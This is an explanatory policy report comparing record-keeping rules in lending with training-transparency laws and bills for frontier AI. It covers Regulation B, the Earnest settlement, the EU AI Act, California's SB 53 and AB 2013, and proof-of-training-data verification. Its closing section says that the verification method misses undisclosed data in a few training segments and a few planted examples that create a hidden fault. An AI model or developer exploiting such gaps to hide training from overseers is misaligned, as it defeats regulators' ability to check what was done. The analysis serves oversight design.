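The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the act took effect. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, says the rule followed earlier moves by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision. In July 2025, for instance, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact.

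Lenders must still give reasons and keep application files for 25 months, but a federal examiner is now much less likely to ask which fairer models they considered.

Deleting the development history would still be risky for the lender. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. An applicant refused in 2026 has five years to sue, so she could bring her case under a different administration. The history could also matter in a disparate-treatment case, where the question is why the lender preferred one model to another. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a separate housing law that covers mortgages, and states also have their own laws.

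### Massachusetts and Earnest

On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The signed agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, lists the state's allegations and Earnest's new duties. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of law, and because the case was settled, no court will rule on the allegations.

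The state's main complaint about the models concerned the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Until 13 September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on this figure. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card before assessing whether they could repay.

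Several of the other allegations were about records:

- Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendations. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice for recording them.
- Earnest's policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending policy. Its compliance officer never received one.
- Employees chose the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu that at times omitted factors the model used, such as the cohort default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another.
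- Earnest later used software to generate the reasons. When it failed, employees had to work out why the model had refused someone without being able to see why.
- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

The state also alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce earlier refinancing decisions. A list of inputs can't reveal this fault, because a model trained to predict repayment and a model trained to copy past underwriters could use the same nine facts about an applicant. Only a training record would show that the second model had learned from the underwriters' decisions, along with any bias in them.

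Under the settlement, Earnest must list, at least once a year, all underwriting models "used or developed" at the firm. The list must include the training algorithms, the training and test data, the parameters of each model in active use, the dates of use and the results of fair-lending tests. Earnest must run those tests every year and define events that require extra ones, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also hold its teams accountable for documenting all decisions when they develop a new model.

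For each application, Earnest has to record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction and the outcome, including any later default. It must keep documentation of each decision for four years, almost twice as long as Regulation B requires. Earnest also needs methods for checking every reason in every refusal letter, and it may no longer use the cohort default rate or a school's rank as an input.

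These duties improve on Regulation B because they connect the decision to the model. But if a lender retrained every quarter and updated its inventory once a year, the inventory might record only one of the four sets of parameters. The agreement also doesn't specify how long Earnest must keep old inventories. "Developed" could cover rejected models, but a firm might argue that it means only finished ones.

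The attorney general receives a report within about 11 months, then yearly reports for three years, and can ask for the underlying data on Massachusetts consumers. The public sees none of this unless the state brings another case. The agreement binds only Earnest, and other states would have to negotiate their own. That might now be harder, because Massachusetts relied partly on disparate impact under the federal act, though it also alleged unfair practices under its own consumer law.

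### The AI Act's timetable for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general duties for lenders before any case is brought against one of them. It classes the use of AI to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the AI is used to detect financial fraud. The Act could therefore cover the car lender's loan-default model, but it would not cover the lender's nightly fraud model.

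The act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. It's debatable whether the nine-input formula does this, but the decision trees the lender considered almost certainly would. The rest of this section assumes that the formula counts as an AI system.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in use on that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The lender could refit its formula every quarter and argue that the design had not changed, but that argument would be much harder to make if it replaced the formula with decision trees.

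### What Annex IV would preserve

The act requires technical documentation before a system goes into use, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. The table applies the most relevant items to the lender's April retraining:

| Annex IV item | What the lender might write | What an investigator could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The version and its relation to earlier versions | Version 13 refits version 12 on newer loans | The parameters of either version |
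| Main design choices, with reasons and assumptions | The formula let staff explain individual refusals | The test results of the rejected models |
| Training methods, and the origin, selection and cleaning of the data | 218,000 past loans, with a note on exclusions | The loan data |
| Test methods and results, including possible discrimination, with signed and dated reports | Error rates for each group of borrowers | The data on borrowers' ethnicity |
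| Relevant changes over the system's life | An entry for each refit the lender considered relevant | The other refits |

This is a much fuller account of training than Regulation B requires. It also includes computing resources, labelling procedures and what the system is designed to optimise, so a model trained to copy old decisions should be easier to spot than the one at Earnest was.

Annex IV does not mention rejected models. It requires the lender to explain its design choices and any trade-offs it made to comply with the act. A conscientious lender would describe the alternatives in doing so, but another could write that its chosen model offered "an appropriate balance of accuracy and fairness" without disclosing that it had rejected a fairer one.

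The ethnicity data are missing partly by design. The 2026 amendments let firms process sensitive data to detect bias if no other data will do. Firms must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This protects borrowers' privacy, but nobody can then rerun the test, so a court may have to rely on the signed test report. It would help if the report stated how many people were in each group and how many of them were approved, so that others could at least check the arithmetic.

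Annex IV also covers changes that a provider plans to make after launch. If the provider describes them in its original documentation and assesses them before launch, they do not later count as a substantial modification. This resembles approving an updating procedure in advance, but for credit scoring the provider does the assessment itself, and no outside body has to agree that the limits on the changes are sensible.

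### Ten years of documents and six months of logs

Under *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after launch, the longest retention period for model documentation in any regime covered so far. A provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*.

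The same article requires the documentation to be up to date. A lender could update it by overwriting the description of version 12 with one of version 13, then keep only the latest file for ten years. The list of changes would show that the model was refitted, but the older description might be gone. Saving a dated copy of the file with every version would be safer.

The minimum retention period for automatic logs is much shorter. Both providers and the firms that use their systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*). If a borrower complains after a year, the description of the model would still exist, but the log of her own decision might not. Under Regulation B, the lender would have to keep her file for 25 months but could delete the model at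 once. Six months is arguably too short to suit the purpose of a system that decides on five-year car loans, but under the act the lender makes that judgement first.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. *Record-keeping*, a technical guide from the appliedAI Institute, notes that the act doesn't specify which data to record. The institute suggests giving each training run and dataset a unique identifier, so that staff can trace a model back to the data and steps that produced it. For the car lender, this might mean adding one field to each logged decision, which would take little work and make the rest of the archive far more useful.

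### Keeping the record in a bank's existing files

Banks and other financial institutions already subject to governance rules under EU law keep the AI Act's technical documentation and logs with the documents that financial law requires, so they do not need a separate archive. A bank must still produce everything in Annex IV. The act gives banks more relief on monitoring, because a bank that uses a high-risk system meets the basic duty by following its existing governance rules.

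The EBA compared the EU AI Act with banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA wrote to the European Commission describing how existing law already addresses key requirements of the act.

The overlap is greatest for banks with permission to use their own capital models, which already document their data, assumptions and tests. But supervisors read those files to check whether a bank has underestimated its losses. A model can predict defaults accurately overall and still reject too many good borrowers from one group, so the bank would have to add tests that were not required for its capital file. A lender without such permission would have fewer existing records to work from. Linklaters reports that the ECB found only a few firms effectively adapting their data standards to AI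 models, which suggests that some existing files are a weak starting point.

If a lender builds its scoring system around another company's model, the AI Act requires the two to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this duty. Supervisors in Canada and Britain could not give lenders this protection for the components they buy. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt from the duty. If the lender buys a complete system instead, the vendor is normally the provider and keeps the technical file.

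National anti-discrimination bodies will be able to obtain the documents through the authority that enforces the act, if they need them for their work. Borrowers have no such access, but a lender must tell them if it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. They can also ask for an explanation and a human review of an automated credit assessment under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. European borrowers will therefore have a right to an explanation at least a year before the AI Act requires lenders to keep the records needed to check it.

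## Training-transparency rules and bills for frontier AI

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had to document their training under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, although the act's duties on credit scoring do not start until December 2027. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. American states have mostly asked frontier developers for published safety policies and test results instead. California also has a separate law on training data, which Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging in court. Congress is considering three serious bills but has not passed any of them.

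Training transparency means requiring a developer to publish information about how it trained a model, report that information to an authority, or keep it in case someone asks for it.

### Which models the rules cover

Most of these laws apply above a certain amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations. Developers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

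Suppose a developer trains a model with 700 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training compute, C, is then about 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and adds safety duties, so its rules cover this model. The threshold in California and New York is 10²⁶ operations, so the model is not covered there.

The developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶. Both states count later training towards the threshold, so the company has become a frontier developer without starting a new model. It can only know this if it has logged the computation used in every run.

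Some duties also depend on a developer's revenue. California's heavier duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The European Union's training file

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents:

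- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the training methods, the main design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the type, origin, selection and cleaning of the data, the number of data points, and any checks for unsuitable sources or bias
- the computing resources, training time and energy used
- for models with systemic risk, the tests, their results, and any attempts to make the model misbehave

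None of the American laws and bills described below clearly requires this much information about training. But Annex XI only requires the developer to describe its training. The developer does not have to keep the training data, the code or the parameters of old versions, and the annex does not mention abandoned training runs. If the invented developer writes that it removed low-quality web pages, an official could not check from the file alone which pages it removed.

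The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the list into a standard form. Developers filling it in provide evidence of which model it describes, such as a hash if they distribute the model's files or a web address if they offer the model as a service. Of these, only the hash links the form to a particular set of parameters, because a developer can replace the model behind a web address.

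Developers that sign the code's transparency chapter also promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. This bars them from overwriting old documentation with new, a practice that the AI Act's ten-year rule for credit scoring does not clearly prevent. When the code opened for signature, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with Article 53, but neither has promised to keep earlier versions.

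The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can see the file on request. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version, which covers the type and origin of the data but leaves out the computing resources and the reasons for design choices. A bank that buys a chatbot from one of those companies has no direct right to either version.

Developers of most open-source models don't have to keep the file or supply the shorter version, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish a summary of their training content.

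### The European public summary

The summary follows a template from the Commission. The developer names the large public datasets it used, says whether it trained on licensed, user or synthetic data, and describes how it collected web pages. It also lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. If the invented developer scraped five million domains, it would name 500,000. The list would probably include a newspaper's site but not an illustrator's small website.

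The summary gives the size of the data only in broad bands. One band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so two developers in that band could have used amounts that differ by a factor of 10,000. The summary is useful mainly for finding out where the data came from, and it includes very little about how the developer trained the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for a missing or misleading file even if the model has harmed nobody. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, so some older models may have no file yet. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how it will use them.

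### California, New York and Illinois: safety policies and tests

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report with the release date, intended uses, restrictions and summaries of its risk assessments.

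SB 53 does not require the transparency report to describe the training data, the training methods or the amount of computation used. A developer could comply fully without revealing whether it trained its model on text or on the outputs of a competitor's model.

Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers normally send the office a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. If a developer removes trade secrets from a published document, it must keep the removed information for five years. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

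New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had an unusually good record-keeping duty. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as they offered the model, plus five years. Early in 2026, New York amended the act to follow California's wording closely, and appears to have dropped this duty.

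The lost detail matters because a test result can depend heavily on how the developer ran the test. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous laboratory task in 2% of attempts. If a user can try ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

One developer could report the 2% and another the 18% for the same model. A reader would need to know the number of attempts, the instructions, the tools the model could use and the exact version. A published summary might include all of this, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

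New York added some requirements. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, where California normally allows 15 days, and large developers must file a statement about their ownership. The office that receives these filings is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A framework is easier to publish than a training record because it contains fewer commercial secrets. But it describes what the developer intends to do, so outsiders still need evidence of what the developer did.

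California may soon go further than SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. On 18 November, a report commissioned by the governor proposed emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors for AI laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The governor-elect has promised to work with legislators on the recommendations from January. Monitors inside a laboratory could see training records that SB 53 does not require anyone to publish, if the developer keeps them.

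### California's training-data law and xAI's challenge

California's other law, AB 2013, does cover training. Since 1 January 2026, a developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to train it. The law has no computation threshold, so it applies to small developers as well as large ones.

Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a federal court's description of the summary as addressing "twelve enumerated topics". They include:

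- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, in general ranges
- whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- when it collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on one of her drawings. A summary under AB 2013 might name a dataset and the period when xAI collected it, which would give her somewhere to look. But the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

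xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under three constitutional amendments. Broadly, xAI says that California is taking its property without payment, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law that is too vague.

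xAI's trade-secret claim resembles the one trading firms made about their source code, but those firms objected to inspection by officials bound to secrecy. AB 2013 requires the information to be posted on a public website, where competitors can read it. xAI's objection is therefore stronger in principle, although a high-level summary reveals much less than source code.

How much a disclosure reveals depends on the item. A statement that a developer collected web pages between 2019 and 2025 would hardly help a competitor, but the name of a company that sold the developer an unusual dataset might, because the competitor could go to the same seller.

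On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's AI training data transparency law against xAI while the case continues. He found that the company had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI failed to meet the demanding standard for emergency relief, but the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). Developers therefore still have to comply, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) notes.

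xAI appealed. California told the appeals court that public transparency is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In a brief supporting transparency, described on its page Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the free-speech organisation argued that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems. The court heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports.

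*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the campaign group CAIDP, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. That weakens the claim that a developer can't publish a summary and stay in business, though the two companies may have less unusual data to protect. The European summary weakens it further, because a developer that offers the same model in the EU has to publish the main domains it scraped and can hardly keep them secret in California.

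AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, and no public authority receives a fuller version of the summary. If a developer left out an embarrassing dataset, an outsider would find it hard to notice.

### The FRONTIER Act

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three federal bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

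The first, the FRONTIER Act, exists in two versions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version as pending in a House committee. In November, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revision that includes a federal minimum standard and a new category for risks from AI systems that improve themselves. The details below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

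Much of it resembles SB 53. A large developer would publish a safety framework, and any frontier developer would publish a report on each new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's languages, intended use, restrictions and risk assessments, but not its training data or computation.

The main addition is inspection by outsiders, at two levels:

| | Yearly audit | Independent verification |
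|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Much the same, but the report must describe any material limits on access |
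| Reader of the report | The public and officials, with redactions | Officials and the developer, at least every six months |

The second question is much more useful, because a developer with a weak framework could pass an audit on the first question every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

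The sections on transparency and auditing would not require a developer to log its training runs or keep old versions of a model. Suppose an auditor asks in December which data the invented developer used in a run the previous February. If the developer has deleted that information, the auditor can report a gap, but the developer may not have broken any rule on keeping training records.

The developer could also stop an auditor from taking notes or removing documents. That is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it means the auditor's files can't replace the developer's.

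The developer would have to keep the full audit report for as long as it deployed a frontier model, plus five years, and keep material that it redacted from other publications for at least five years. The text is inconsistent about who sees the full audit report. Officials would receive the redacted copy under one passage, but the under secretary responsible for AI security would receive an unredacted one under a general rule on redactions.

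A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The ban on false statements covers the model report but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already operates. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent organisations to check the models.

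Requiring permission would give the regulator strong leverage over records, as it does with EU banks' capital models, and that leverage would be greatest before release. A licensing law would also need a clear rule on later training, or a developer could get one version approved and then change it substantially.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its three sponsors announced in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

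An evaluator on site can ask engineers about a training run while they still remember it, and can check whether the written account matches the systems. On-site evaluation may be the best way to read training records without publishing them. Outside Congress, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants.

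The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is the obvious input to limit. If a developer were held to 10²⁷ operations a quarter, officials could not check compliance from one finished model, because the developer might have used half of its computation on failed experiments. They would need a log of every large run. The SAFE AI Act could therefore do more for training records in practice than the bills that rely on public reports.

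The bill's weakness is that most of its measures, other than emergency powers to halt a model, would not take effect for 18 months. The emergency powers would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those delayed measures would start in September 2028.

The executive branch is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If developers have not kept the records the auditors need, these auditors will face the same difficulty as the auditors under the FRONTIER Act.

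In February, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced a narrower bill, the CLEAR Act, which would require companies to disclose the copyrighted works they used to train generative AI. It would help authors and artists, but wouldn't cover the rest of the training process.

### What developers publish, report and keep

The table leaves out the MONITOR and SAFE bills, whose main contribution is access before release. New York's act largely follows SB 53.

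| Rule | Publish | Report to an authority | Keep for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content | Notice of a systemic-risk model, its safety report, and serious incidents | A file on design, data, computation and tests |
| SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | Incidents and summaries of internal risks | Information removed from publications |
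| AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | Nothing | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Framework, model reports and redacted audits | Incidents, internal risks and verifiers' reports | Full audit reports and information removed from publications |

Only the rules in the first and third rows require information about the training data. The European file is also the only entry in the last column that describes the training itself. A Californian official who wanted to know how a developer had trained its model would need another legal power to demand the information, and the developer might no longer have it.

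### Training that continues after release

Developers often keep training a model after they release it. Suppose that in June the invented developer trains its model further on new programming data. The model becomes much better at finding security flaws in software, but its name, price and website stay the same.

| Rule | Does the June training require a new or updated record? |
|---|---|
| EU technical file | Yes, and signatories of the code's transparency chapter keep the old version |
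| EU public summary | Yes, if the new data change what it should contain, normally within six months |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer counts the model as substantially modified |
| AB 2013 | Yes, if the training materially changes what the model does or how well |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Unclear |

AB 2013 is clearest, because its definition of a substantial modification expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. SB 53 largely lets the developer define the term, but the developer must explain its criteria in its framework. The Code of Practice is strictest for models with systemic risk. A signatory that deliberately makes a material change to such a model's capabilities should finish an updated safety report before releasing the change.

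The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed". Its examples are a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, and the release of its parameters. The June training changes what the model can do but arguably not how the developer deploys it. The developer could therefore claim that it does not have to write a new report, even though the model has become more dangerous.

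An official could reply that the retrained version is a "new" model, but the bill doesn't define "new." The regulator would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria, but these would have to fit the definition, so adding changes in capability to the definition itself would be safer. The bill already counts later training toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so its drafters clearly knew that training can continue.

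Even the better definitions can miss a large change made in small steps, like the drift in the car lender's fraud model. The EU's six-month interval for the public summary limits this problem for data. Under the code, developers should also update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. None of the American rules in the table expressly requires developers to add up small updates.

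### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers tell the public. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item disclosed. The indicators cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it.

The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training computation, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The 12 companies other than IBM averaged roughly 36.

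The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers added harder indicators, including some on how companies acquire data, and scored several companies, such as xAI, for the first time. A fair comparison would apply the same indicators to the same companies in both years. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not compete to build the most capable model, so it probably has less to lose from openness.

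The index also gives credit for disclosure without checking whether it is true. A developer that publishes a false figure for its computation could score higher than one that publishes none.

The researchers collected the scores before AB 2013 took effect and before the Commission could impose fines. Later editions could show whether the two public summaries have made developers more open about data. They will show much less about the European technical file, because a company can write an excellent one for the AI Office without earning any points.

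## What frontier AI rules could take from finance, and where the comparison fails

The rules for frontier AI mostly require developers to describe their work, while the better financial rules also require firms to keep evidence that an outsider can check. Several of these would transfer easily to AI, but others work only because a bank supervisor can count loan defaults or take away a bank's permissions, and AI regulators usually can't do the equivalent of either.

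### A name, a time and a trigger

The simplest rule to borrow is the RTS 6 requirement that trading firms record what changed in their software, when it changed, who made the change and who approved it. Suppose the invented AI developer pauses a training run, removes a collection of chemistry papers from the data and restarts. A year later, an investigator wants to know whether staff removed the papers for safety or because of a copyright complaint. She could ask the approver named in the record, but a sentence giving the reason, which RTS 6 does not expressly require, would answer her question directly.

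Frontier models change so often during development that it is hard for a person to review every change. A model may go through training on huge amounts of text, further training on selected data, reinforcement learning and safety training, each run by a different team, and engineers may adjust settings every day. A manager who has to approve every adjustment will soon approve them without reading them, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed his 711 warnings. Software can log the small changes, but a named person should approve large ones, such as starting a big run, adding a data source, letting staff use the model, and releasing it. If an AI agent made the change, the record should give the agent's version and the person who authorised its work.

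Names and times help little if the developer can decide that nothing important has changed. A rule could set a numerical trigger, for example requiring new tests and a new record once later training has used 5% as much computation as the last fully tested version. For a model trained with 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the trigger would be 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer then used 10²⁴ operations on each monthly update, the fifth update would exceed it.

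The amount of computation used in an update is a poor guide to danger, though. A short period of further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, while a much larger run on new languages might add little risk. A better rule would add a second trigger based on behaviour. The developer would run the same short tests after every update, and do a full evaluation if any score had moved too far from that of the last fully tested version. This would still miss abilities that nobody thought to test. It's easier to set limits for the car lender's fraud model because it does only one thing.

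### Keeping old versions and listing internal models

The dispute over trading source code suggests that regulators should separate a duty to keep records from a duty to hand them over. Frontier developers can afford the storage. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing 1,000 copies saved during training would cost about $340,000 a year, at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month. Copies that let someone resume training are several times larger, but even a few million dollars is small compared with the cost of training such a model.

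Theft is a more serious worry than cost. A thief could do little with the ten parameters in the car lender's formula, but could run a stolen frontier model without any of its safeguards. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping old versions encrypted and offline, and giving the regulator only their hashes. If an investigator later obtained a file through a court, its hash would show whether anyone had altered it. The developer will also have to delete some training data, for instance because a licence has expired, so the rule should let it keep a description, a hash and the reason for deletion instead.

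Bank inventories are another useful precedent because they cover models that nobody outside the bank has seen. According to the Federal Reserve, banks commonly keep information on models "under development or in use". Including unreleased models matters even more for AI, since a developer's staff may use its most capable model well before the public can. An entry in a developer's inventory could give the model's version, its training computation, its latest tests, the person responsible, and who or what can use it.

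Developers could fairly object that they train many small experimental models, and that a full list would make the important ones hard to find. A leaked list would also tell competitors what the company was working on. A threshold would help with the first problem. The developer might list any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and any smaller one that it lets operate its internal systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. An inventory fits that approach well because it covers the whole company and includes unreleased models.

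### How an outsider could check a training record

A developer could keep all these records and still lie in them. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make "general and unverifiable claims" about their training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to test such claims, called proof-of-training-data. It builds on a broader framework that Shavit had sketched for verifying rules on large training runs, and works as follows:

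1. The developer computes a hash of every item in the training data and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed. The seed fixes the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it will see the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves the parameters. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and the training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives a verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
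4. The verifier recalculates the seed from the data, and checks that the starting parameters and the order match it.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data that the model had supposedly just seen.
6. The verifier re-runs a few segments and checks that each one ends close to the next checkpoint.

The seed makes it hard to invent a false history later. In simplified form:

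seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is the hash function, the d's are the items of data, and r is a random number that lets the developer repeat an experiment with a different seed. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and therefore the order of all the data. A developer that trained on stolen emails therefore can't easily find a legitimate dataset that would have produced the same model.

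The memorisation test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. Researchers measure bad prediction with a number called the loss:

memorisation of a text = average loss on unseen texts − loss on that text

This figure normally rises sharply at the checkpoint just after the model trains on the text, then falls. Suppose the invented developer claims that segment 7 contained medical papers. If checkpoint 7 predicts those papers no better than papers it was never trained on, the claim is probably false.

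Choi and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters and simulated several kinds of cheating on it. The tests exposed a fake history made by joining two training runs, invented checkpoints, and claims to have used data that the model never saw. The memorisation test could not detect undisclosed extra data, because the verifier did not know what to look for. Re-running the segment of training could reveal the extra data, even when it was computer code that made up only 5% of the segment's data.

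The memorisation and seed tests cost the verifier as little as 1.3% of the original training computation, because they need only a sample of the data. Re-running segments costs more. If the invented developer divided its run into 1,000 equal segments, re-running 20 would add another 2%. If a fraction f of the segments contained undisclosed data, and the verifier chose segments at random, the chance of testing at least one bad segment would be roughly:

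1 − (1 − f)²⁰

If a verifier checks 20 of 1,000 training segments at random, the chance of finding at least one bad segment is 88% if 100 are bad, but only about 10% if five are. An unusually large change in the parameters can help the verifier choose which segments to check, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

The method has other serious gaps:

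- It can't yet detect a single copyrighted book, or a few examples planted to create a hidden fault.
- It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist until the model produces them. In the invented developer's case, that leaves out about a fifth of the computation.
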